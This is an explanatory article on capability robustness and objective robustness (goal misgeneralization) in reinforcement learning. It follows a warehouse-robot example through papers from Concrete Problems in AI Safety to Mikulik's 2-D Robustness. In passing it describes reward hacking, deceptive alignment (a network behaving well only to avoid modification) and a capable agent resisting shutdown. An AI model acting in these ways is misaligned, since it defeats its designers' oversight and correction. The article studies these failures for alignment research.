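# Capability robustness and objective robustness in AI alignment research

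## Two ways a trained system can fail in new conditions

Capability robustness and objective robustness are two properties that a machine learning system can keep or lose when it leaves the conditions of its training. The terms come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A system with capability robustness stays competent in the new conditions, while a system with objective robustness keeps acting toward the goal that its training rewarded. A system can have either property without the other, so it may lose its skill, or keep all of it and pursue a goal nobody intended. Most research on these properties concerns reinforcement learning.

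### From reward to policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a learner that must discover which action to take in each situation to maximize a number called the reward.

Suppose a warehouse robot's job is to fetch parcels. Several times a second, it receives camera images and a reading of its own position, then chooses whether to move forward, turn, lift or stop. The rule that turns observations into actions is the robot's *policy*. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The designers also write a reward function, which here gives 1 whenever the robot sets a parcel down at the packing table and 0 otherwise. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook,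 describes reward as a single number at each time step that indicates how well the robot is doing.

Nobody shows the robot how to drive. At first it moves more or less at random and occasionally makes a delivery by chance. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the actions leading up to the reward become more likely in similar situations. After many attempts, the designers stop adjusting the weights and have a policy that fetches parcels.

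Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, writes the aim of the process as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest value

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting situation, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that the policy and its environment produce together. For the robot, $V$ is the average number of parcels it delivers in a run. A situation that never comes up in training contributes nothing to the average, whatever the policy would have done there.

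### What the training runs leave undecided

Suppose the parcels were always at dock 4 during training. Everything else varied, including the robot's starting corner, the aisles blocked by pallets, and the lighting. Then management moves the parcels to dock 9.

This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later. Statisticians think of the training situations as draws from a probability distribution, which in this case gave parcels at dock 9 a probability of zero. Researchers call the new situations *out-of-distribution*.

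Suppose one policy recognizes parcels and drives to wherever they are, while another drives to dock 4 and picks up whatever it finds there. As long as the parcels are at dock 4, both policies take the same routes and make the same deliveries, so they have the same $V$ and no reward the designers give can favor one over the other. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call it goal-environment ambiguity when two different objectives make the same policies optimal in every training situation.

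Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of an agent that must reach an object that is also the only red thing around. Selecting agents for reward then selects them just as strongly for reaching red things. Turner also argues that reward works on a network only by strengthening the computations that led up to it, and he does not expect trained agents to make reward itself their main aim. One commenter beneath the essay grants that learned policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything, but doubts the particular departures from reward-seeking that Turner describes. The warehouse example holds whoever is right, because it relies only on the red-object point, which is hard to dispute. When reaching dock 4 always goes along with reward, training strengthens both.

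Ordinary testing will not help either. Engineers usually check a trained system on new examples of the same sort as the training examples, and the two policies still tie on new runs with parcels at dock 4. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that sets the chance element in training. The resulting models did equally well on data like the training data but behaved differently from one another on stress tests, which used deliberately altered or specially selected inputs. This happened in every application they tried. They call a training procedure that produces such models *underspecified*. *Predicting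 is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent.

Underspecification is easy to confuse with a more familiar problem, in which the training data favor the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs did not show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. For the warehouse robot, by contrast, a parcel-seeking policy would have scored as well at dock 4 as a dock-seeking one. Training could have produced the parcel-seeking policy, but the designers had no guarantee that it would.

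### At the empty dock

What does the robot do on the morning after the move?

The robot may stop in the aisle or turn in circles, because the stack at dock 9 now fills a part of the camera image that had always shown bare floor, and the network's outputs for such images are close to arbitrary. This is a *capability failure*, which means the system no longer acts competently.

It may drive expertly to dock 4. It finds a way around a blocked aisle, brakes for a forklift, lines itself up with the dock and lowers its fork onto nothing. This is *goal misgeneralization*: the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended, although the feedback in its training was correct. (Until 2022 researchers called it an objective robustness failure.)

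Or it may drive to dock 9 and fetch the parcels, as its designers hoped.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the same three outcomes for a policy that has learned to reach a fixed spot in a small maze. It also reports the first experiments in which trained agents showed goal misgeneralization. In one of them, an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

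The word "expertly" matters here because a robot that blindly replayed one memorized sequence of movements would also end up at dock 4, and it would be odd to credit that robot with a goal. It would drive into any pallet placed in its way, whereas a competent robot would still reach the dock when circumstances changed. Langosco and colleagues name varied training as a precondition of goal misgeneralization for the same reason, since without variety, learning algorithms tend to memorize action sequences that break at the first disturbance. The varied starting corners and blocked aisles were therefore essential, because they taught the robot to drive anywhere, but its training never separated parcels from dock 4.

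The phrase "although the feedback was correct" also matters. If the designers had rewarded the robot for arriving at dock 4, the fault would lie in the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls that goal misspecification, an objective that does not capture what its designers want. The paper distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even with a perfectly specified objective, and adds that one system can suffer from both. The reward function offers a rough way to tell them apart, since a system that exploits a bad reward function scores well on it, while the robot at the empty dock scores zero on the reward that trained it.

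### Why dock 4, and in what sense a goal

Dock 4 was a *proxy*, something that accompanies the rewarded outcome in training but may not accompany it later. A warehouse has many possible proxies. For example, the parcels at dock 4 may also have been under a yellow lamp, beside the north wall, and at the end of the longest aisle.

Since the rewards don't distinguish among these, which one the robot learns depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on one solution among the many that fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended objective, or that give the learner useful information more often. The dock is a simpler proxy because its location is a pair of coordinates that the robot can compare with its own position, while recognizing a parcel takes a lot of image processing. The dock also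 provides information more often, because the robot can get closer to it at every step, while a delivery comes once in a long drive.

Chance also affects the result, because training starts from random weights. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the starting point can help determine which of two equally good solutions emerges. A designer may be able to guess a bias in advance, but measuring it is safer. For instance, Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that a target's shape tended to steer their maze agents in new surroundings more than its color did.

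A system's *behavioral objective* is the goal it appears to pursue, judged from what it does. After the move, the robot's behavioral objective is to reach dock 4. Before the move, its behavior fitted "fetch the parcels" and "drive to dock 4" equally well, so an observer had no grounds for choosing between them. Even the trip to the empty dock doesn't rule out every alternative, since "drive to the yellow lamp" explains it just as well. Someone would have to move the lamp to find out which goal fits. An attributed objective is a hypothesis about what the system will do next, and a later test can overturn it.

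Shah and colleagues count a behavior as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. They took this idea from the intentional stance, the philosophical practice of explaining a thing's behavior as if it had beliefs and aims. They state that the model does not need to represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it. Calling dock 4 the robot's goal therefore does not imply that the robot wants to go there.

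*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a stronger notion, *internally-represented goals*, which a policy has when it consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored outcome. The robot's network might contain something like this, with a stored target and a route planner that works toward it. Or it might contain a collection of steering habits that together bring the robot to dock 4 from any corner. Someone standing in the aisle could not tell the difference, and the diagnosis of goal misgeneralization is the same in both cases.

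### One score for two failures

Someone reading a performance report often can't tell whether the robot stalled or went to the wrong place, though someone standing in the aisle could. The figures below are invented, but any delivery log would have this form.

| What the robot does after the move | Deliveries in 100 training runs | Deliveries in 100 runs after the move | Arrivals at dock 4 in 100 runs after the move |
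|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls in the aisle | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives to dock 4 | 98 | 0 | 97 |
| Fetches the parcels from dock 9 | 98 | 96 | 0 |

Engineers would normally compare the two delivery columns and call the drop between them a lack of robustness. By that measure, the stalled robot and the robot at the empty dock are equally bad. Only the last column distinguishes them, and nobody would think to record it unless they already suspected that the robot had learned to aim for the dock.

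This partly explains why researchers long treated robustness as a single quantity. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests of average performance on shifted data as the backbone of the experimental literature on robustness, and warn that averaging can hide finer patterns. Langosco and colleagues say that earlier work on out-of-distribution behavior largely did not distinguish the two failures. This is understandable, because much of that work concerned systems that label images, where the distinction is hard to draw. A wrong label may come from a breakdown or from the skillful use of a feature that no longer means what it meant in training, and the label looks the same either way. An agent that moves through an environment takes a series of actions, which gives an observer much more to judge by.

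A finer score does not solve the problem. Suppose the designers subtract 0.01 from the robot's score for every meter it drives. A 60-meter trip to the empty dock now loses 0.6 and standing still loses nothing, so the competent robot scores worse. Shah and colleagues observed this ordering in a simulated agent that had learned to visit colored spheres by following an expert guide. When they replaced the guide with one that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully and collected large penalties, whereas standing still or moving randomly would usually have scored 0 or 1. But a robot that wandered the aisles aimlessly for 60 meters would also lose 0.6, so a low score alone does not identify the cause of the failure.

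The cause of the failure matters when someone tries to repair the robot. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures. But if the ratings are wrong, better predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy plans more competently toward the wrong goal. In the warehouse, a more accurate map might well get the stalled robot moving again, but it would also take the other robot to the empty dock by a shorter route.

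## Robustness as one of three safety problems (2016 to mid-2019)

Before 2019, AI safety researchers usually sorted failures by whether the designers had given the system the right objective. They called a wrong objective a specification problem. If the objective was right but the system failed in new conditions, they called it a robustness problem. The robot that stalls in the aisle and the robot that drives to the empty dock were both trained on a correct reward, so both would count as robustness problems.

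### Distributional shift in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior. It lists five research problems, grouped by where the design went wrong, and uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as the running example.

Two of the problems begin with a wrong objective, which would cause harm even if the robot learned perfectly. The robot may knock over a vase because its objective ignores vases (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no more messes (reward hacking). Another problem, scalable oversight, arises when designers can judge an outcome correctly but can't do so often. The robot should treat a stray cellphone differently from a candy wrapper, but it can't ask about every object. The remaining two problems can occur even when the formal objective is correct. In unsafe exploration,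 the robot tries something disastrous while it is learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In distributional shift, it uses cleaning strategies learned in an office on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues describe systems that have a correct formal objective and would behave correctly if they had perfect beliefs, but fail because of too little data, badly chosen data, or a model that isn't expressive enough. Their examples of distributional shift fit this account. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, often with high confidence. An agent that runs a power grid overloads it because it wrongly concludes that some region is short of power. The grid agent pursues a goal, but correct information about the region would prevent the damage.

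Correct information would not stop the robot from driving to dock 4, since a better map would only get it there sooner. The condition about perfect beliefs implicitly assumes that a system trained on an objective ends up pursuing that objective.

The paper's technical treatment has the same limit. With $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the later one, a system should usually do well on $p^*$, and it should know when it is doing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. For prediction tasks, one remedy assumes that the right answer $y$ to a given input $x$ stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, so that $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$. Engineers can then give each training example the weight

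$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

so that inputs that will be common later count for more. Amodei and colleagues warn that nobody can test the assumption, and that the estimates can vary wildly unless the two distributions are close. In the warehouse, parcels at dock 9 had a training probability of zero, so there is no example to reweight and the formula divides by zero. The demand that a system should know when it is doing badly looks more promising, but an alarm for unfamiliar camera images might well go off for both robots.

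Taylor (2016) similarly divided work on advanced systems into value specification and error tolerance, but conceded that the line between them can be blurry because people also value protection from programmers' mistakes.

### A performance score hidden from the agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to check by computer whether an agent's objective is right. The team, mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built game boards of at most ten by ten cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent learns from a reward function $R$. A second function, the performance function $R^*$, measures what the designers want, and the agent never sees it. A board poses a robustness problem if $R$ and $R^*$ are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

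The four specification problems were interruptions by a human, irreversible side effects, absent supervisors and loopholes in the reward. The four robustness problems were self-modification, friendly or hostile surroundings, distributional shift and safe exploration. Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the boards.

The boat race is a specification problem. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The hidden score measures its net clockwise progress over 100 steps. An agent can collect as much reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile as by completing laps. Both algorithms learned to do this, getting high rewards but making little progress around the track.

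In the lava world, a robustness problem, the agent must cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. It trains on one layout and is tested on layouts where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points on the test layouts and A2C averaged −78.5. An agent that walks into a wall for all 100 steps scores −100. Some agents did that and others ran straight into the lava, behavior that Leike and colleagues call erratic.

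As far as anyone can tell from the results, these were capability failures, but the test was unlikely to reveal any other kind. Leike and colleagues deliberately did not train the agents on many versions of the lava world, because the shifted bridge would then have been another familiar variation. With so little variety in training, an agent that runs into lava where the bridge used to be may just be repeating a memorized route. If an agent on some other board had skillfully pursued the wrong goal under a correct reward, the two functions would still have been identical, and its low score would have been counted as another robustness failure.

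Leike and colleagues also used their division to suggest that safety research should put specification problems first. An agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because becoming more robust will probably earn it more reward, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

The argument partly covers the robot at the empty dock. If its designers resumed training after the move, the correct reward would favor deliveries from dock 9, whereas no amount of further training on the boat race's reward would teach the boat to complete laps. But Leike and colleagues also describe robustness as an instrumental goal of intelligent agents, meaning that it helps them achieve whatever other goals they have. This is true of skill. A robot aiming for dock 4 will get there more often if it can cope with strange camera images and blocked aisles. Going after parcels instead would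 not help it reach dock 4. The incentive to become more robust can therefore improve a robot's driving without changing its destination.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

On 27 September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post that added assurance to the existing categories of specification and robustness. Specification is about getting a system to do what its designers want, robustness about keeping it safe when conditions disturb it, and assurance about people's ability to monitor and control it in operation. Vika's announcement of the post, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), quotes Ortega and Maini as expecting their views to evolve but thinking the three areas broad enough to organize current and future research. A series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which includes Rudner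 and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), adopted the same three categories and gives each its own paper.

Ortega and Maini also distinguished three senses of "specification". The *ideal specification* is what the designers want. The *design specification* is what they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is the one that best fits the system's behavior. In the table below, the boat comes from the gridworlds and the robots from the warehouse example.

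| System | Ideal specification | Design specification | Revealed specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that shuttles over one tile | Complete laps | Enter arrow tiles clockwise | Enter arrow tiles clockwise |
| Robot that drives to dock 4 | Deliver parcels | Deliver parcels | Reach dock 4 |
| Robot that stalls | Deliver parcels | Deliver parcels | Stand in the aisle, or nothing coherent |

The boat fails because its design specification differs from the ideal one, while the robot at dock 4 fails because its behavior differs from its design specification. Researchers later used the three specifications to define goal misgeneralization, but in 2018 the terms were used more loosely. When someone on a mailing list for safety engineers compared AI systems to the monkey's paw of the horror story, which grants wishes to the letter, Alexander (2018) replied in *AI and safety* that DeepMind's blog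 called this the distinction between revealed and ideal specifications, and added that the discrepancy is not peculiar to machine learning or even to software. The comparison fits the boat, which does exactly what its reward function encourages, but not the robot, whose designers specified the right behavior and didn't get it.

It is also unclear which of the three main categories that robot belongs in. Its behavior departs from what the designers want, which sounds like a specification problem, but only after the parcels move, which sounds like a robustness problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which Maini co-wrote, uses "design specification problems" for cases where the agent's incentives conflict with what the user intends, and counts an externally caused change in the agent's situations as a robustness problem. The robot's incentives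 were fine, so on this usage it has a robustness problem.

So does the stalled robot. In the table, both robots have a correct design and a faulty behavior. The revealed specification at least gives an observer somewhere to write down "reach dock 4", but the scheme has no term for whether the robot was any good at what it did. (Assurance might help people catch either failure, since it covers monitoring, but it doesn't say what kind of failure they have caught.)

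### Benign and malign failures

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had distinguished two kinds of failure by whether the system remains competent in February 2018, some months before the DeepMind post. In what he called a *benign failure*, a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a *malign failure*, the system still behaves competently but pursues a goal nobody intended.

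Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities. Benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but only malign failures systematically work against human values, because they steer the outcome toward whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail. He thought that ruling out every benign failure in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but he considered malign failures less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

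His hope rested partly on an argument about where malign failures can come from. Training improves a network only through what it does on the training data, so a part that never does anything there can't have become intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must draw on parts that were active in training. Researchers who could read a network's internal workings might therefore find the danger by watching the network run on ordinary training data, without guessing which strange situation will set it off. In the warehouse robot, whatever steers it toward dock 4 is active on every training run. One commenter took the argument to assume that systems do not generalize well beyond their training. Christiano answered that it requires only that the intelligent parts do something during training, and the commenter accepted this. Christiano also warned that the subject is subtle and that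 loose reasoning about it easily goes wrong.

He also admitted that the line is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person prefers, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system will search hard for something the person doesn't want. The predictor has made an ordinary mistake, which sounds benign, but the system as a whole competently pursues the wrong goal. Whether this is a failure of competence depends on which part of the system one looks at.

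The robot at dock 4, which lowers its fork onto nothing, is a malign failure in Christiano's sense. But his category is wider than goal misgeneralization because it doesn't require correct training feedback. A system that skillfully pursues a badly written reward could also fail malignly.

### The reward-result gap

In the reward modeling paper, Leike and colleagues approached the problem through the reward. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent then learns from the rewards the model gives. One benefit they claim is that people who understand the reward function know what the agent is optimizing for, though they later describe how this can fail.

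They call the failure the *reward-result gap*, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from an agent's behavior to a reward function that the behavior seems to maximize. For the robot at dock 4, the original reward is for deliveries and the recovered one is for reaching the dock. The concept is very close to objective robustness, and it covers cases where the reward is correct but the result is wrong.

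Leike and colleagues expected the gap to have ordinary causes, though. They write that even with a correct reward function, an agent may fail to converge to the best policy because rewards are too sparse or the wrong size, badly chosen settings stall training, or the agent explores too little. They also list changes in the situations the agent meets and inputs crafted by an adversary. Most of these describe an agent that hasn't learned its task well enough. The robot that drives to dock 4 had converged and had learned its task as well as anyone could measure, but the gap still appeared.

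They say that distribution shift, a change in what the agent observes, could make the policy's output useless, which is also closer to the case of the stalled robot. They consider the same change more serious for the reward model, because engineers can sometimes repair a policy with further training as long as the reward model still works. That repair could help either robot, but only after somebody notices that it is needed.

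The reward-result gap is a broad diagnosis that also covers the stalled robot, since a policy that freezes in the aisle fails to match a reward for deliveries. Leike and colleagues suggest that designers may need to adapt the reward model to the agent's shortcomings, for instance by steering the agent away from unsafe states. The approaches they list for narrowing the gap are adversarial training (practice on inputs chosen to cause failures), estimates of the agent's uncertainty, and better inductive biases. They do not say which approaches would suit an agent that had lost its skill and which would suit one that had learned the wrong goal.

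### Kohli and Shah on safety as reliability

In a June 2019 interview, Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team for safe and robust AI, argued against treating safety as separate work (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). He rejected the idea that safety research slows progress. Someone driving a kilometer may well arrive without a seatbelt, he said, but someone driving around the world is much more likely to finish with one. In his view, every machine learning practitioner should ask whether a system generalizes, which is the same as asking whether it is robust.

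Kohli took software engineering as his model. Training examples only partly describe the behavior people want, so engineers have to check whether the system has learned the intended behavior or merely memorized the examples. His team looked for failures by choosing each new test based on the system's previous answers. It also tried to prove properties of a network for every input in a region. A few equations can describe such a region, he explained, much as four walls, a floor and a ceiling enclose every point in a room. He said that "you can only verify what you can specify", so he thought the hardest part would be deciding what to prove.

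Wiblin nearly stated the missing distinction. He observed that Windows 98 showed a blue screen and stopped when it failed, but a machine learning system might go ahead and do things nobody intended, perhaps without anyone noticing until later. Kohli replied that software in general has this problem, since a program that never halts is also a big problem, and that he would not separate machine learning from other software on these grounds. His reply doesn't really address Wiblin's point, because a program stuck in a loop is more like the stalled robot than the one that drives expertly to dock 4.

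Yet one of Kohli's examples shows how a tester could tell the robots apart. He said that even when a self-driving car completes a route without any mistake, the way it drove offers clues about its policy, which the tester can use to choose the next route. A tester who watched the warehouse robot this way might suspect that it was heading for a particular place, and move the parcels to find out.

Rohin Shah, later first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, responded in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of alignment research. He liked the analogy with programming and said it had shaped his own thinking. But he thought long-term AI safety was different because mistakes can be extremely harmful and, at the same time, nobody can write a formal specification of what people want. Mistakes with traffic lights can be harmful too, but he guessed that engineers can specify the safety rules formally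 and check the program against them. Shah granted that Kohli recognized the difficulty of specification, but saw it as different in kind from earlier engineering problems. He suspected that Kohli would disagree, and wasn't sure why.

Shah's objection is a good one for advanced systems with open-ended tasks, but it is again about specification. The warehouse robot's designers can specify its task well, and mistakes there do little harm. A formal check of the rule "deliver the parcels wherever they are" would show only that both robots break it.

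Shah came closer to the other question elsewhere in the same issue, when he discussed Vanessa Kosoy's work on agents that learn with an advisor's help. He wrote that an AI system seemed extremely unlikely to take an irreversible, catastrophic action by accident, and that he worried much more about a system doing so intentionally, while optimizing against people. Kosoy replied that, from an appropriate perspective, most such intentional actions can also count as ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward channel may seem to be acting against its designers, but it also lacks information about which states give a false reward. By the same reasoning, the robot at dock 4 is ignorant because it never learned that the reward was for parcels.

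## Robustness is divided into capability and objective (August 2019 to 2020)

In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* which objective, if any, a trained system will pursue. Earlier schemes had mostly assumed that it would pursue the objective it was trained on. In August, one of the co-authors applied this question to robustness and split it into two quantities.

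### A search inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what people build a system to do from the goal, if any, that the system itself works toward. They call a system an *optimizer* only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

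A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for network weights that score well on the *base objective*, the reward or loss that the designers chose. The network it produces usually isn't one. But suppose the warehouse robot's network compares a dozen routes before each move, predicts where each would take the robot, and picks the one that ends closest to a stored location. This network runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below", because it is one level below the training algorithm. The objective of its search is the *mesa-objective*. (They warn against picturing a small agent living inside the network. The network as a whole is the mesa-optimizer.)

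Nobody writes the mesa-objective down. The robot's designers choose a reward for deliveries, while the stored location is whatever training happened to leave there.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* includes a small model of when training would favor such a search. Suppose training has a total effort $P$ to spend on $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Effort spent on ready-made responses has to be divided among all $N$. Alternatively, training can build a search that does $x$ units of work in whatever situation it meets, at a one-time cost of $f(x)$. The useful work done in each situation is then

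$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

An extra unit of search is worth having as long as building it takes less than $N$ units, where $N$ is the number of situations, so the limit rises from 1 unit with one situation to 1,000 with a thousand. The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable simplifying assumptions. Still, it suggests that the varied training that teaches a robot to drive anywhere may also encourage it to plan, which requires an objective.

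### Why a good training score does not settle the goal

The paper writes the relationship between the two objectives in two lines, on the assumption that the network acts optimally by its own mesa-objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

In the first line, training picks the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. In the second, a network with weights $\theta$ picks the policy $\pi_\theta$ that does best on its mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Because the mesa-objective does not appear in the first line, training can't choose between networks that behave the same way but have different objectives, just as it couldn't choose between the two policies at dock 4. After training, the base objective no longer plays a role, and only the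 mesa-objective guides the network's behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. Later it encounters mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. It may reliably find the blue doors, which they call *robust alignment*, or reliably find the red objects, which they call *pseudo-alignment*. In the second case, they write, the agent's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They mention only in a footnote that the agent might fail to generalize at all.

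So far this repeats the case of the robot at dock 4, but another example in *Risks from Learned Optimization* goes further. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. Because the reward always arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, the training data contain enough information to work out that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press as often as they can, so training doesn't favor either one. Richer data help only if they make the two agents behave differently.

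A network may also learn a proxy instead of the base objective because pursuing the proxy can take less computation. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but left them with desires for food, company and freedom from pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny and use it mainly to explain the concepts. They also argue that pursuing a proxy is simpler than pursuing the base objective, because the network needn't model how the proxy leads to the reward. A network that improves in small steps might therefore become competent at pursuing proxies first, and come to pursue the base objective only later, if at all.

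Designers could try to eliminate each proxy by training in situations where it and the base objective disagree, but the number of possible proxies makes this difficult. If ease of learning depends only on an objective's length in bits, an objective 20 bits long has about a million shorter alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number. Even a network that behaved correctly in all these situations might be doing so only to avoid modification, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

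All of this was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer.

### Two axes instead of one

On 30 August 2019, Mikulik published *2-D Robustness*, a short note on an idea that he, Hubinger, van Merwijk and Skalse had used while writing the paper but had found no natural place for. He wrote that a mesa-optimizer can do badly on the base objective in a new situation either by breaking or by competently achieving something else, and he matched these to Christiano's benign and malign failures respectively. Both count as failures of robustness, so he proposed to treat robustness as having two dimensions, "something like" capabilities and alignment.

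The warehouse robot can end up at any of the four corners of this space.

| | The goal survives the move | The goal does not survive the move |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence survives** | Fetches the parcels from dock 9 | Drives expertly to dock 4 |
| **Competence does not survive** | Sets out for the parcels and gets stuck | Sets out for dock 4 and gets stuck |

Mikulik's text treats the bottom row as a single failure, and in practice it often is, because someone watching a robot turn in circles can't see where it would have gone. But if an engineer got both stuck robots moving, one would be useful and the other would behave like the robot at the empty dock.

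More robustness is always better on a one-dimensional scale, but Mikulik argues that this isn't true of the two-dimensional version, where robust capabilities are good only to the extent that robust alignment comes with them. People might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. He considers the competent failure more dangerous in general, because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down, provided its capabilities extend to situations in which people try to do so.

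### When more competence makes things worse

Mikulik gave no numbers. The following calculation is an illustration of his claim and not part of his note.

Let $c$ be the probability that a system's competence survives a distribution shift and $g$ the probability that its goal does, and suppose that the two are independent. Success is worth 1. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal costs $L$. An incompetent system achieves nothing and is worth 0, whatever its goal. The expected value is

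$$c\,g - c\,(1-g)\,L = c\,\bigl(g - (1-g)L\bigr)$$

Competence multiplies the bracket, so it magnifies whatever is there. If the bracket is positive, more competence makes the system more valuable. If it is negative, more competence makes it more harmful. The bracket is positive only when

$$g > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

When the wrong goal costs ten times what success is worth, $g$ must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91.

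| Probability that the goal survives ($L = 10$) | Expected value at $c = 0.5$ | Expected value at $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.60 | −1.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

In this example, making the system more competent nearly doubles the expected damage, even though its goal survives four times out of five. Making the goal more reliable helps at any level of competence above zero, and helps most when the system is very competent.

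The result depends heavily on $L$. For the warehouse robot, a trip to an empty dock wastes a little time and battery. If that loss is a tenth of the value of a delivery, the threshold is about 0.09, and the robot's engineers should improve its driving without much worry. At $L = 100$, the threshold is 0.99. Mikulik's warning therefore matters most for systems that could do a lot of damage by competently pursuing the wrong goal, but this calculation doesn't identify those systems.

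The assumption that incompetence is worth 0 is also generous to his case. The power-grid agent in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* caused harm by being mistaken. If incompetence costs $K$, the threshold becomes

$$g > \frac{L-K}{1+L}$$

With $L = 10$ and $K = 5$, this is about 0.45. If breaking down is at least as bad as pursuing the wrong goal, more competence always helps.

Independence is the weakest assumption, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives an example of how it can fail. A cleaning robot wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans well because of this mistake, and will stop if it learns more about the world. So even a system above the threshold could behave worse as it becomes more competent.

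### No measure for either axis

Mikulik acknowledged that robustness as a single quantity has a clear measure, the drop in performance on the base objective. He had no obvious way to measure either of his two axes, and recommended the two-axis picture as an intuition.

A commenter beneath *2-D Robustness* proposed a way to measure the capability axis. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward function from the system's behavior after the shift. A new system would then be trained until it did as well on that reward as the original, and the number of training steps would be the measure of capability. For the robot at dock 4, the inferred reward would be for reaching the dock, and a new robot would need long training to reach it as reliably. For the stalled robot, the inferred reward might be for standing in the aisle, which a new robot would learn almost at once. In principle, the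 measure correctly ranks the first robot as more capable. However, inferring a reward from behavior usually requires an assumption about how competently the system pursues that reward, which is what the measure is supposed to determine.

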